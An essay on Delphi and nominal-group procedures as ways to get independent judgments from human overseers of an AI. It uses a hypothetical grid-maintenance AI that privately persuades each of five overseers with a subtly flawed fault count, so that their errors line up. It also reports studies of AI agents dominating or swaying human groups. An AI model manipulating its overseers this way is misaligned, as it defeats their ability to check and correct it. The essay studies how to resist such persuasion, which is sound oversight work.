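# Delphi and Nominal-Group Procedures for Independent Judgment Among Overseers of an AI

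## How the two procedures work, and the problem of one AI addressing several overseers

The Delphi procedure and the nominal group technique are methods for collecting a group's judgment while limiting how much its members influence one another. In a Delphi procedure, the members never meet. They answer anonymous questionnaires in rounds, see a summary of the panel's answers between rounds, and can revise their own. The average of the last round counts as the panel's answer. In the nominal group technique, members meet, but they write down their ideas in silence before anyone speaks, and they vote or rank in private at the end. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s for questions that lacked enough data and had to be answered by expert opinion. The management scholars Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971.

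Human oversight of AI poses the same problem of group judgment, with the complication that one AI may address all the overseers. An overseer is a person with authority to approve, reject or correct what an AI proposes. Suppose an AI runs maintenance for a regional power grid and proposes to drop a set of manual inspections, arguing that they cause more faults than they catch. Five overseers have to accept or reject that conclusion. The AI speaks with each of them alone, answering their questions and addressing their particular doubts. The five then vote by secret ballot without having conferred, and four approve.

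This panel did well by the usual standards for group decisions. Its members never met, so no senior engineer could dominate the discussion, and nobody voted to please a colleague. But all five heard the same argument from the AI, and if it has a flaw that is hard to spot, the four approvals may all rest on the same mistake. The AI here is a shared persuader, a source that argues to every member of a panel. People disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the overseers' judgments strictly apart, some would have the overseers meet to look for flaws in the argument, and some doubt that either arrangement helps much once everyone has heard the same case.

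### The Delphi procedure

Delphi grew out of dissatisfaction with committees. Norman Dalkey, one of its inventors at RAND, reported in a short conference paper, *Delphi* (1967), that the person who talks most tends to steer a group's opinion, and that studies had found no significant link between success in steering a group and competence on the problem. He matched each part of the procedure to a fault of meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. Controlled feedback, a summary passed between rounds in place of open discussion, cuts down on irrelevant and repetitive material. Taking a statistical average at the end removes the need to reach agreement, which eases some of the pressure to conform.

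Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical Delphi sequence. A facilitator writes the questions and summaries and runs the rounds. In the first round, the facilitator asks the panelists which issues matter, and they answer in their own words. The facilitator merges the replies into one list and uses it to build a structured questionnaire that asks for numbers, such as dates, quantities or probabilities. The panelists fill this in during the second round. The facilitator then sends everyone the median (the middle answer when all are ranked by size) and the two quartiles (the points that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). From the third round on, panelists can revise their answers after seeing these figures. Anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles may have to explain, still anonymously, why they think the majority is wrong.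 The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the panel's judgment is the equally weighted average of the final answers.

RAND's first exercise followed most of this sequence. Seven experts had to think as a Soviet planner would, choose the best American industrial targets, and estimate how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, a RAND introduction to the method, says that the seven answered five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first, an interviewer asked each expert to reconstruct the reasoning behind the estimate and break it down by industry. A second interview,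 after the third questionnaire, cleared up ambiguities.

According to heise online, the first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, though it once prints 367 instead of 360. In RAND's own account, Brown reports that the ratio of the largest answer to the smallest fell from about 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The starting ratio matches heise online's figures, but 360 is only 2.2 times 167. In both accounts, the ratio shrank by a factor of more than thirty. The dates are a little uncertain too, as heise online puts the secret report in November 1951, while Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, credits himself and his colleague Olaf Helmer with introducing controlled feedback in 1953. An abridged version became public about ten years after the event, and Dalkey and Helmer (1963) brought it to an academic readership in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method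 to the Use of Experts*.

Unlike the classical form, the exercise had no open first round, since the experts were already defending a number in the first interview. The interviews also gave the RAND team far more contact with each panelist than a mailed questionnaire would have. The seven experts came close together on how many bombs it would take, but Brown notes that their choices of targets stayed quite distinct, and steel was the only industry they all chose. Nobody could check the number of bombs against a true answer. Dalkey conceded in 1967 that, for questions of that kind, an observer can say only that opinions converge.

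Dalkey saw three causes of convergence and could not yet separate them: social pressure, information passed through the feedback, and second thoughts. RAND had some evidence on second thoughts from a small exercise in 1964. Its researchers gave twenty almanac questions to a group of 23 people, with feedback between rounds, and to a control group of 11, who answered again without feedback or a reminder of their earlier answers. By the second round the control group had converged about as much on all but two questions, and its answers were as accurate. A good part of a panel's apparent learning from its own members may therefore be individuals reconsidering their answers. This matters for overseers because a person can reconsider an argument alone.

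Delphi panelists exchange more than numbers, though. Brown walks through a four-round example in which experts estimate the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert gives a figure and rates his own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The facilitator sends back the median and the quartiles.
2. Each expert reconsiders and gives reasons. Those with low figures cited birth control and rising prosperity, among other things; those with high figures cited medical advances and better farming.
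3. The experts receive a summary of the reasons on both sides, and say which arguments fail to convince them and why.
4. The experts read the counter-arguments, along with majority and minority views on birth and death rates, and give a final figure. The median of these figures is the panel's answer.

By the last round, an expert has read an argument for a high number, an argument for a low one and objections to both, without learning who made them. The anonymity is meant to help people judge the argument rather than the person. A side effect in the power grid example is that if one overseer repeats an argument from the AI in round two, the facilitator will pass it on to the others as an anonymous colleague's argument.

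Many later studies use a shorter version that skips the open round, runs only one or two repeats, and sends back a median without reasons. Rowe and Wright complain that these shortcuts make studies hard to compare. They recommend asking every panelist for reasons, including those whose answers fall in the middle, because two people can give the same number on different grounds. This advice suits an oversight panel well, because four approvals based on separate considerations are worth more than four that all rest on the AI's best point, and a tally alone would look the same in both cases.

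The stopping rule also varies. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the method's use across fields, lists stability, consensus and a preset number of rounds as reasons to stop. Stability and consensus are easy to confuse, but they treat dissenters very differently. Suppose two of the five overseers keep refusing the AI's proposal. Under a stability rule the facilitator stops and reports a divided panel, whereas under a consensus rule the facilitator asks again and the two receive another notice that they are in the minority. Rowe and Wright call it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement when panelists have good reasons to differ. Dalkey also regarded a spread of opinion in the final round as the normal outcome.

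### The nominal group technique

A nominal group meets around a table and can finish in an hour or two, while a paper Delphi may take weeks. Delbecq and Van de Ven designed the nominal group for planning, where the first job is to identify the problems and options. A nominal group on the power grid would run roughly as follows.

The facilitator asks the five overseers one question, such as "What could go wrong if the inspections stop?" They write down their answers in silence for about ten minutes. In the round-robin that follows, each person in turn reads out an idea and the facilitator writes it on a flip chart in the speaker's own words, until nobody has any left. Members don't debate the ideas at this stage, but they may jot down new ones prompted by the others' lists. The round-robin takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. Members then discuss the items for 30 to 45 minutes, asking what they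 mean and explaining their own. They may combine or add items but not remove any. Finally, each member privately ranks or rates the items, and the facilitator adds up the results. The total determines the group's decision, even if members seemed to favour something else during the discussion.

The word "nominal" means that the participants are a group in name only for part of the session. Psychologists had earlier used the term more strictly. In a 1958 study by Taylor, Berry and Block, members of nominal groups worked entirely alone, and the researchers pooled their ideas afterwards. These groups produced more ideas than people who sat together. The equivalent for judgments is a statistical group, in which someone averages the answers of people who never interact. In Delbecq and Van de Ven's technique, participants work alone at the start and end of the session and talk in between.

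Rowe and Wright treat the two procedures as variants of one approach, and in their view this conversation may be the only substantive difference between them. Everyone in a nominal group knows who said what, and an eloquent member can sway the others in a way that an anonymous paragraph cannot. The private ranking at the end comes too late to undo that influence. But a member who hears a weak argument can question it immediately and follow up on the answer, whereas a Delphi panelist has to send an objection through the facilitator and wait a round for the reply.

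The names of the two procedures also overlap. Rowe and Wright use "estimate-talk-estimate" for the nominal group technique, in which people do talk, but other writers use it for Delphi, where the "talk" is a written summary. The distinction was already loose when *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; Olaf Helmer under his full surname) allowed for simplified versions of Delphi in face-to-face discussion. When someone credits "estimate-talk-estimate" with a result, it is worth checking whether the participants spoke to one another.

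### Two meanings of "independent"

Supporters of both procedures say they yield independent judgments. "Independent" has two meanings here, and a panel's judgments can be independent in one sense but not the other.

In one sense, judgments are independent when the members do not influence one another. RAND arranged this by physically separating participants. *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, a photograph from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, shows them in separate cubicles, and its caption gives independence and anonymity as the reason. A Delphi panel is independent in this sense only until the first summary goes out. After that, members' answers may influence one another, but through a channel the facilitator controls. In a nominal group, members do the silent writing and the ranking independently, but they influence one another a good deal in between.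 Both procedures still give whoever runs them substantial control over what passes between members and when.

The other sense concerns errors. Two overseers' errors are unrelated if one being wrong about a proposal makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong about it. Error correlation is the degree to which overseers go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The value of having several judges depends heavily on it. Suppose five overseers each misjudge one proposal in five. If their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on about 6 proposals in 100. If they always err together, the majority will be wrong on 20 in 100, the same as a single overseer. Most panels will fall between these extremes, and there are formulas for those cases.

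Keeping members apart does not guarantee that their errors will be unrelated, because people who have never met can make the same mistake if they studied the same textbook. It is not always necessary either, since members who argue with each other may find that they all relied on the same bad assumption and drop it.

Invented figures for the power grid show how a shared persuader exploits the gap. Suppose that dropping the inspections would add 100 hours of outages a year, and that each overseer will approve if he or she expects fewer than 75. On their own, the five would estimate 60, 80, 104, 130 and 170 hours. The median, 104, is close to the truth, and only one overseer would approve. Now suppose the AI speaks to each overseer in private and persuades each to halve the estimate. The estimates become 30, 40, 52, 65 and 85, the median drops to 52, and four overseers approve. No member has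 influenced another, so the panel is still independent in the first sense. But all five now err in the same direction because one source has moved them the same way, which is called correlated persuasion. Recruiting fifty overseers instead of five would not help if the AI halved all fifty estimates.

Dalkey pointed out in 1969 that the median of a set of estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates are. When the true value lies within the range of answers, the median is generally closer than more than half of them, and Dalkey thought that in practice the range was very likely to include the truth. In these figures, the answers run from 60 to 170 before the AI speaks, and the median, the middle overseer's estimate, is closer to the true value of 100 than the other four are. After the AI speaks, the highest answer is 85, so the whole panel is below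 the true value and two of the five overseers are closer to it than the median is.

Worse, the gap between the panel's quartiles has shrunk from 50 hours to 25, which makes the panel look healthier than before. A facilitator might well read the narrower gap as growing confidence, especially since Dalkey found in RAND's 1968 experiments that average error rose with the spread of answers. He also found more error than random scatter would account for and attributed the excess to bias, so panels had common leanings long before any AI addressed them. If the true figure had been 50 hours, the AI's argument would have corrected the panel and the ballots would have been the same, so the vote alone cannot distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

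RAND's researchers worried about persuasion. Brown quotes Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, who listed "specious persuasion" among the influences that Delphi reduces by doing away with committee activity. Dalkey and Helmer, in a passage reproduced on the methods wiki Sustainability Methods, warned that face-to-face confrontation can leave experts with "a predisposition to be swayed by persuasively stated opinions of others." Both warnings concern persuasion by fellow panel members. Separating the members is a sensible defence against that, but it does not protect them from a persuader who addresses each of them separately, as an AI with several overseers could.

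The early designs allowed for a source shared by the whole panel. Brown suggests that panelists might put factual questions to a "resource analyst", a member of the facilitator's team or an outside specialist who would research the answers and send them to everyone, with references. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it lets one person's error reach every panelist at once. The references offer some protection if somebody looks them up. An AI that briefs each overseer in turn is in much the same position, except that it is also arguing for an outcome.

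Dalkey described a related problem in 1967. He observed that a group has at least as much information as any of its members, and by the same logic at least as much misinformation. He thought people who praised groups usually overlooked the second point. He suggested that group estimation should include actively suppressing misinformation, but said there was no way yet to tell whether questionnaires with feedback suppressed any.

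## The case for keeping judgments separate

Dalkey and Helmer objected to dominant speakers, irrelevant exchange and pressure to conform. In each case, conversation changes people's answers for reasons that have little to do with the question. Dalkey called the irrelevant exchange "noise", meaning talk that may look like problem-solving but concerns the interests of a member or of the group. On conformity, he cited the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments in the 1950s showed that people often go along with a group's wrong answer against their own judgment.

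Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein restate the case in *Noise* (2021), though they use the word in a different sense. They mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree, as when two judges pass very different sentences for the same crime. They advise collecting judgments from several people independently and then combining them. Averaging four independent judgments halves the noise, and averaging a hundred cuts it by nine tenths. If people confer first, some of this benefit is lost, because those who speak early or confidently sway the others. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that averaging does not reduce a bias everyone shares.

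In the power grid panel, averaging the overseers' estimates lets high guesses offset low ones. Before the AI speaks, the overseers estimate 60, 80, 104, 130 and 170 hours, against a true 100. These estimates are off by about 33 hours on average, but their mean, 108.8, is off by only about 9. The squared error of a group's mean always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers, which here is 1,563 minus 1,486, or 77.

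If the five meet and each moves halfway towards the group's mean, their average squared error drops from 1,563 to 449. The variance drops by the same amount and the mean stays at 108.8, so the overseers agree more but the panel's estimate is no more accurate. If they instead move halfway towards a confident colleague who said 60, the mean falls to 84.4, its error grows from 9 hours to nearly 16, and a second overseer drops below the 75-hour line for approval.

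Errors cancel when judgments are averaged only if they fall on both sides of the truth. *Noise* explains this condition in terms of bias, and *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* requires estimates to be independent and symmetrically distributed around the correct answer. Real panels meet the condition only roughly, so the case for keeping judgments separate needs experimental evidence as well as arithmetic.

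### Dalkey's experiments

RAND ran a series of experiments in 1968, and Dalkey published the results the next year. Most of the subjects were students from the University of California, Los Angeles, whom RAND paid to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. In his summary, Dalkey reports 10 experiments and about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. In the body of the work, he reports 11 experiments, with close to 5,000 answers to some 300 questions on each of several rounds. The body's figures are preferable because they introduce the detailed results.

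Two experiments compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. The first involved ten graduate students working as summer consultants at RAND, split into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire, and the questions one group discussed were the ones the other answered by questionnaire. For the questionnaires, the students sat in separate cubicles and gave four rounds of estimates, receiving medians and quartiles between rounds.

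In the discussions, a leader picked at random listed everything the group knew. The members then devised several ways of working out an answer, made an estimate by each and tried to agree. They agreed on all but one of the twenty questions. According to Dalkey, the researchers' working assumption was that such a structured discussion would do better than the questionnaires.

The questionnaire median was more accurate than the face-to-face consensus on 13 questions and less accurate on 7. If each method were equally likely to be more accurate on any question, the questionnaires would do at least this well about 13 times in 100. An analysis of variance found no significant difference, but another test, which ranked all the answers by accuracy, did favour the questionnaires. The experiment may be older than the rest of the series, because Dalkey's October 1967 paper describes what looks like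 the same experiment as having taken place "this summer".

In that paper, Dalkey concluded that if the discussion groups had opened with anonymous guesses, the median of those guesses would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached after a thorough discussion. This is an inference, since nobody asked those groups for opening guesses, but it is the most direct support in RAND's work for writing judgments down before discussing them. The questionnaires, however, produced better answers in the second round than in the fourth, and Dalkey could not tell whether the students had grown tired or had run out of useful information.

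The second comparison used 23 people. They answered twenty questions alone, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered again. They were then warned about the usual faults of meetings, discussed the questions in seven groups of three and one pair, and answered individually a third time. Two further experiments tested whether people improve by thinking again without feedback. The table gives the number of questions, out of twenty, on which the group's median moved closer to the truth, stayed the same or moved further away.

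| What happened between two estimates | Closer | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 people saw the medians and quartiles | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same people then held small discussions | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| A group rethought alone for a day | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| A parallel group had feedback after the day | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Another group rethought alone for half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Discussion changed more medians than feedback did, but it made almost as many worse as better. It also came after feedback, which may already have produced the easier gains. Rethinking alone brought no gain after a day and a small loss after half an hour. This conflicts with RAND's 1964 exercise, in which people who reconsidered without feedback did as well as those who had it. By Dalkey's figures, only the half-hour group in the later experiments improved once it received feedback, with nine medians better and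 five worse. The one-day group had six of each, although Dalkey says the groups improved.

No single row in the table is convincing on its own, but the pooled figures for feedback are firmer. Between the first and second rounds, the median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, with 80 unchanged, and none of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. These results support private answers with a limited exchange between them over complete isolation, which did worse.

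Dalkey also drew on a doctoral study by Robert Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some using Delphi and others using any methods they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the other forecasts on 2. Campbell then had the teams discuss some of the indices face to face, which made seven of nine forecasts worse for the teams that had used Delphi and six of nine better for the teams that had not. Dalkey concluded that discussion degrades group estimates more often than not. Campbell's results suggest only that discussion is more likely to hurt a panel that has already pooled its private answers well. Later reviews of Delphi have far more data on how its accuracy compares with that of other methods.

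A panel of overseers can draw only limited conclusions from these experiments because they used almanac questions. The students could not look anything up, and no experiment gave them hard information between rounds. When RAND circulated the panelists' reasons along with the medians, accuracy did not improve, but those reasons were only further opinions. An overseer who has found a fault in the maintenance records can pass on something more useful. The questions were also factual, and Dalkey left testing value judgments for later.

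### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

Dalkey noticed that his panels converged more than they should have. How far a student moved depended largely on the student's distance from the median, and much less on distance from the true answer. He called these two influences the "pull of the median" and the "pull of the true". For a given spread of answers, panels were further from the truth in the second round than in the first.

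The medians still tended to improve, partly because the people who kept their first answer, the "holdouts", had been more accurate to begin with than the people who changed. When the others drifted towards the middle, the group moved towards the holdouts and usually towards the truth. Dalkey suggested weakening the feedback to preserve this benefit, for instance by telling each person only where their answer ranked, so that nobody had a median to aim at.

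Four decades later, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) argued in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that the main problem with sharing answers is excessive convergence. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into twelve sessions of twelve. Each student sat in a cubicle, answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times each, and was paid only for accuracy. On two of the questions, the students did not see one another's answers. On two they saw the group's mean after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers.

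When the students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers shrank greatly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The researchers also report that as the answers bunched together, the truth tended to end up near the edge of their range or outside it, so an official relying on the panel would look for it in the wrong place. The students also grew more confident, though the group had not become more accurate. The influence was mild compared with that of a meeting, since nobody argued, pulled rank or could see who had said what.

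The main result needs qualifying, because the group's error did fall slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the mean, and some statistical tests supported this. The error fell because most students guessed too low on these questions and a few guessed far too high, which inflated the mean they saw. When asked how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, students gave a median of 170 and a mean of 838, while the true figure was 198. A student who shifted a little towards 838 would often end up closer to 198 by accident.

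Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, judged influence more favourably. They put people in online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the candies in a jar. Everyone answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network. Each person had four neighbours in the decentralized networks, while in the centralized ones a single person was connected to all the others, who had no other neighbours.

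In the decentralized networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and it fell in 12 of 13 trials. Becker, Brackbill and Centola concluded that under some general conditions "influence, not independence" gives the most accurate group judgments. In the centralized networks, influence undermined the group's accuracy, according to a Northwestern University summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*. Centola's *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022) treats centralization as the key network property behind crowd wisdom.

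This reply counts against one version of the case for separation, the claim that any contact between judges spoils their answers. It does not address the effect of open discussion, because the participants never spoke. They answered privately and then saw an anonymous average, which is much closer to a Delphi questionnaire than to a committee, and the harmful network was the one with a dominant member. In the helpful networks, the spread of answers fell by about 43 percent, from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error fell by only about 11 percent. Becker and colleagues therefore agree with Dalkey and with Lorenz's team that convergence overstates the gain in accuracy, though they disagree about whether there is a gain.

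Part of that disagreement comes from the starting answers. On 21 of the 24 counting and pricing estimates in the decentralized networks, the first answers were skewed so that a pull from the median towards the mean should help, the same quirk as in the Zurich footnote. Becker's team had anticipated the problem and added percentage questions, where 18 of 35 estimates had the helpful pattern. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling study, had already argued that it makes no sense to ask whether influence helps in general, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that network structure and the starting answers have to be considered together.

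An oversight panel can choose which members see each other's answers, but it cannot know in advance which way its members lean. If most of them share a bias, exchanging answers may only bring the panel's judgments closer to that bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes this outcome, in which a group appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

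### Talkative members and agreeable ones

Recent experiments that put AI systems into groups show that the social pressures Dalkey and Helmer worried about operate in text chats and with AI colleagues. The experiments provide little evidence about accuracy.

SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a study by Nia Nixon and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine. Small groups of students had about eighteen minutes to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain to reach a stranded climber as a storm built. In 16 of the 33 groups, one of the three members was an AI with the persona of a fellow student. The AI talked more than anyone else in every group it joined and contributed the least new information. The two students in its group responded to each other less and had a weaker sense of belonging and standing in the group. These findings closely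 match RAND's old complaint about talkative committee members.

AI agents can gain influence in a discussion just by writing longer messages. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI delegates representing different personas discussed how a group should divide a budget. Delegates instructed to send long messages moved the final budget closer to what their personas wanted, and those who spoke later also had more influence. Instructions to be more analytical made no significant difference. People may respond differently, but a panel that meets to talk can also reward those who say the most if nobody guards against it.

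The closest recent evidence on conformity comes from a study by Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in June 2026. Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) reports that 360 Americans imagined joining a new company and chatted with three coworkers about disputed subjects such as guns, immigration and abortion. The coworkers were AI agents that consistently took either liberal or conservative positions, and the participants knew they were AI. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), participants averaged +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones.

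A second experiment accounted for participants' prior politics, and the gap narrowed to half a point. Prior ideology explained 22 percent of the differences between participants, while the mood of the chat explained only 4 percent. The effect is modest, but these coworkers had no power over anyone's career and no feelings to hurt. The study measured what people wrote in the chat, which Dolan (2026) notes in *People shift their political opinions to match the room* may not match what they privately believe.

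Much of the problem for an oversight panel is that members' stated views can differ from their private ones. An overseer who privately doubts the AI's proposal but writes an agreeable message to three approving colleagues has withheld the information the panel exists to collect. Being outnumbered may also change what people think, not just what they are willing to say. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that three AI agents shifted people's opinions further than one did, though only on one topic and when the agents disagreed with the person.

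### Recording verdicts before anyone confers

On this view, each overseer should record a verdict before hearing any other overseer's. This takes little extra effort. The panel can still meet afterwards, and if the discussion goes badly, it still has the original answers. Even in the experiments most favourable to social influence, each person first answered alone.

The record has to include each overseer's estimate as well as their vote. In the power grid case, a tally alone would not show that the four initial rejections rest on estimates ranging from 80 to 170 hours. If the estimates were recorded, a reviewer could see that a later shift towards approval followed one colleague's estimate of 60 hours. Short written reasons would help show whether the overseer who switched had learned something or had merely been outnumbered.

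All the answers should also be in before anyone sees a total. If a facilitator announces three approvals while two overseers are still deciding, those two face the pressure that the secret ballot was meant to remove. A senior engineer who mentions a view in the corridor before they have answered creates the same pressure.

The evidence is less clear about what should happen next. Dalkey's pooled results favour one round of anonymous feedback, and his first comparison does not support going on to a fourth round. A panel that does share its answers should keep the first-round spread as its measure of uncertainty, because the later spread will probably understate it. The panel should also pay attention to members who don't change their answers. In RAND's experiments, these holdouts were more often the ones who had been closer to the truth, although holdouts are sometimes just stubborn.

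## The case for letting overseers argue with one another

A vote records people's conclusions but not their reasons. Suppose one member of the power grid panel notices a flaw in the AI's figures. The figures count every fault logged on the day of an inspection as caused by the inspectors, even faults that the inspectors found and repaired. The AI had persuaded her to lower her estimate from 170 hours of outages to 85, and she now returns to 170. The panel's estimates become 30, 40, 52, 65 and 170. The median stays at 52, and the mean rises from 54.4 to 71.4, which is still under the 75-hour threshold for approval. Her discovery undermines the AI's whole case, but her new estimate affects the result no more than if it were a hunch. If she could tell the other four about the flaw, they could check the log in an afternoon.

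People who favour discussion object that averaging throws away information that could correct the panel. They also worry that the other four overseers may have accepted a bad argument in private, where nobody can point out the flaw and going over it alone may only make it more familiar. Overseers should therefore put up with some risk from loud or senior colleagues, since colleagues are also the people most likely to catch their mistakes.

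### Sackman's attack on Delphi

Sackman, who worked at RAND, was one of Delphi's harshest early critics. His *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies for the US Air Force and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it.

Sackman objected mainly to the way Delphi produces consensus. He counted agreement as authentic only if people reached it by learning from one another and testing opposed arguments. He argued that Delphi panelists mostly comply instead, because the median looks correct to them as soon as they see it and anyone who holds out threatens the rest with another tedious round. He compared the process to a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seemed to drift, and people who heard each other's estimates of the movement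 soon settled on a shared figure.

Sackman also drew on a 1938 study by McGregor that is closer to the problem of a shared persuader. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When he gave them official figures for past years multiplied by five, the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. People who saw the true figures mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000, so the misinformed group had agreed closely on a number about five times too high. Discussion would have helped them only if someone in the group had known the real figures.

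Sackman argued that anonymity lets everyone avoid responsibility. The facilitator can attribute the results to the panel, each panelist can blame the others, and the client can deny any involvement. The same objection applies to oversight. If an approval leads to a blackout, investigators will want to know which overseers accepted the AI's fault figures and why. A panel could answer much of this objection by leaving names off the feedback but keeping them on file.

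Sackman also complained that Delphi studies rarely defined "expert". In a Bell Canada study, 25 housewives and 26 specialists made much the same forecasts about communication services in the home. Speed may partly explain results like this. He timed himself on a later Bell Canada questionnaire and finished 207 items in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each. Overseers hold their authority by appointment, so it is fair to ask what each is competent to judge and how long they spend judging it.

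Sackman thought the experiments that favoured separation had tested discussion poorly. Dalkey picked the discussion leaders at random, and Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to keep to a fixed timetable. Sackman cited a 1970 study by Farquhar, in which face-to-face groups made substantially better estimates on a complex software task than anonymous panels did. He did not claim that discussion is always better, because he thought neither side could prove a general claim.

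Delphi's defenders replied in 1975. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had misunderstood the purpose of Delphi, which is to reach a considered judgment where firm data are lacking. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but said this did not discredit the method. Linstone and Turoff (1975) called Delphi more of an art than a science in their edited handbook, *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, whose closing list of pitfalls includes illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. These replies are reasonable answers to the complaint about standards, but they are weaker answers to the charge of compliance, and the handbook itself contains evidence for that charge.

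Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer asked participants to rate nine goals for a transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they circulated a false chart of the ratings for one goal, which was to keep costs down. Some participants moved towards the false average. The ratings mostly recovered once participants saw genuine feedback again, but the mean ended at 5.86, compared with 6.14 at the start. A few minutes of open conversation might have exposed the false chart.

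### Turoff's policy Delphi

In 1969, Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi, a version of Delphi designed to bring out disagreement. In his chapter of the handbook, he describes it as a method for questions that have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". It gives a decision maker the strongest opposed positions and the evidence for each. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

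Participants first define the issue, list the options and state their initial positions. They then explain and weigh the reasons for their disagreements, and reconsider the options. They rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each supporting argument is, and how confident they are that the argument holds. The scales have no neutral midpoint because Turoff wanted people to think until they could take a side, though anyone may decline to judge an item.

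Rating importance and reliability separately would be useful on the power grid panel. An overseer might rate the AI's claim that inspections cause faults as very important but risky to rely on. If three of the four overseers who approve the proposal rate the claim that way, most of the proposal's supporters doubt a claim their approval depends on, and someone should check the maintenance records before the panel decides.

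Turoff also wanted facilitators to find out whether people disagree because they are unsure of the consequences or because their interests differ. More evidence can narrow a dispute about how many outages to expect, but it is unlikely to reconcile a maintenance chief who would lose staff with a finance director who would save money. Turoff asked for at least two facilitators, who could check each other's work.

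In a policy Delphi, between 10 and 50 people take part, and a small committee then uses the results to formulate the policy. The procedure was never meant to replace the committee's own discussion. Turoff doubted that the usual psychological problems would greatly hamper a committee of around ten if its members had enough time and could trust that their remarks would remain confidential. By his reasoning, a smaller group of five overseers may need privacy from outsiders more than anonymity among themselves.

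### Judging other people's arguments

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and for evaluating others' attempts to persuade. People making a case look mainly for points that support what they already think, and they settle for weak ones, but they are more demanding of other people's arguments. Argument should therefore help, because group members who disagree test each other's one-sided arguments, while those of a person thinking alone go untested.

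Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems, wrote down their arguments, and then evaluated arguments supposedly from other people, one of which was actually their own. Among the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

Groups benefit most from arguing when a member who has the right answer can demonstrate that it is right. The standard example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could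 break it. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of individuals and 75 percent of groups solved the puzzle.

The flawed fault count is a mistake of this kind, since anyone can see it once a colleague opens the log. A forecast of next year's outages is different because no overseer can prove it to the others, so confidence and fluency can have more influence on the outcome. A panel whose members already agree is also less likely to benefit from arguing, because people on the same side tend to give each other more reasons for their view.

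The theory implies that an overseer may not need colleagues to make her demanding, because when she listens to an AI she is already evaluating someone else's argument. Even if she is demanding, an AI that answers questions can deal with her objections one at a time until she has none left. A panel can draw on five people's objections, though how much this adds will depend on whether the five would have raised different ones.

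### Facts that only one member holds

Discussion can correct a panel only if the relevant facts come up, and often they don't. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, every member learned the best candidate's weaknesses, but each member learned only some of the strengths. Together, the members of each group still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

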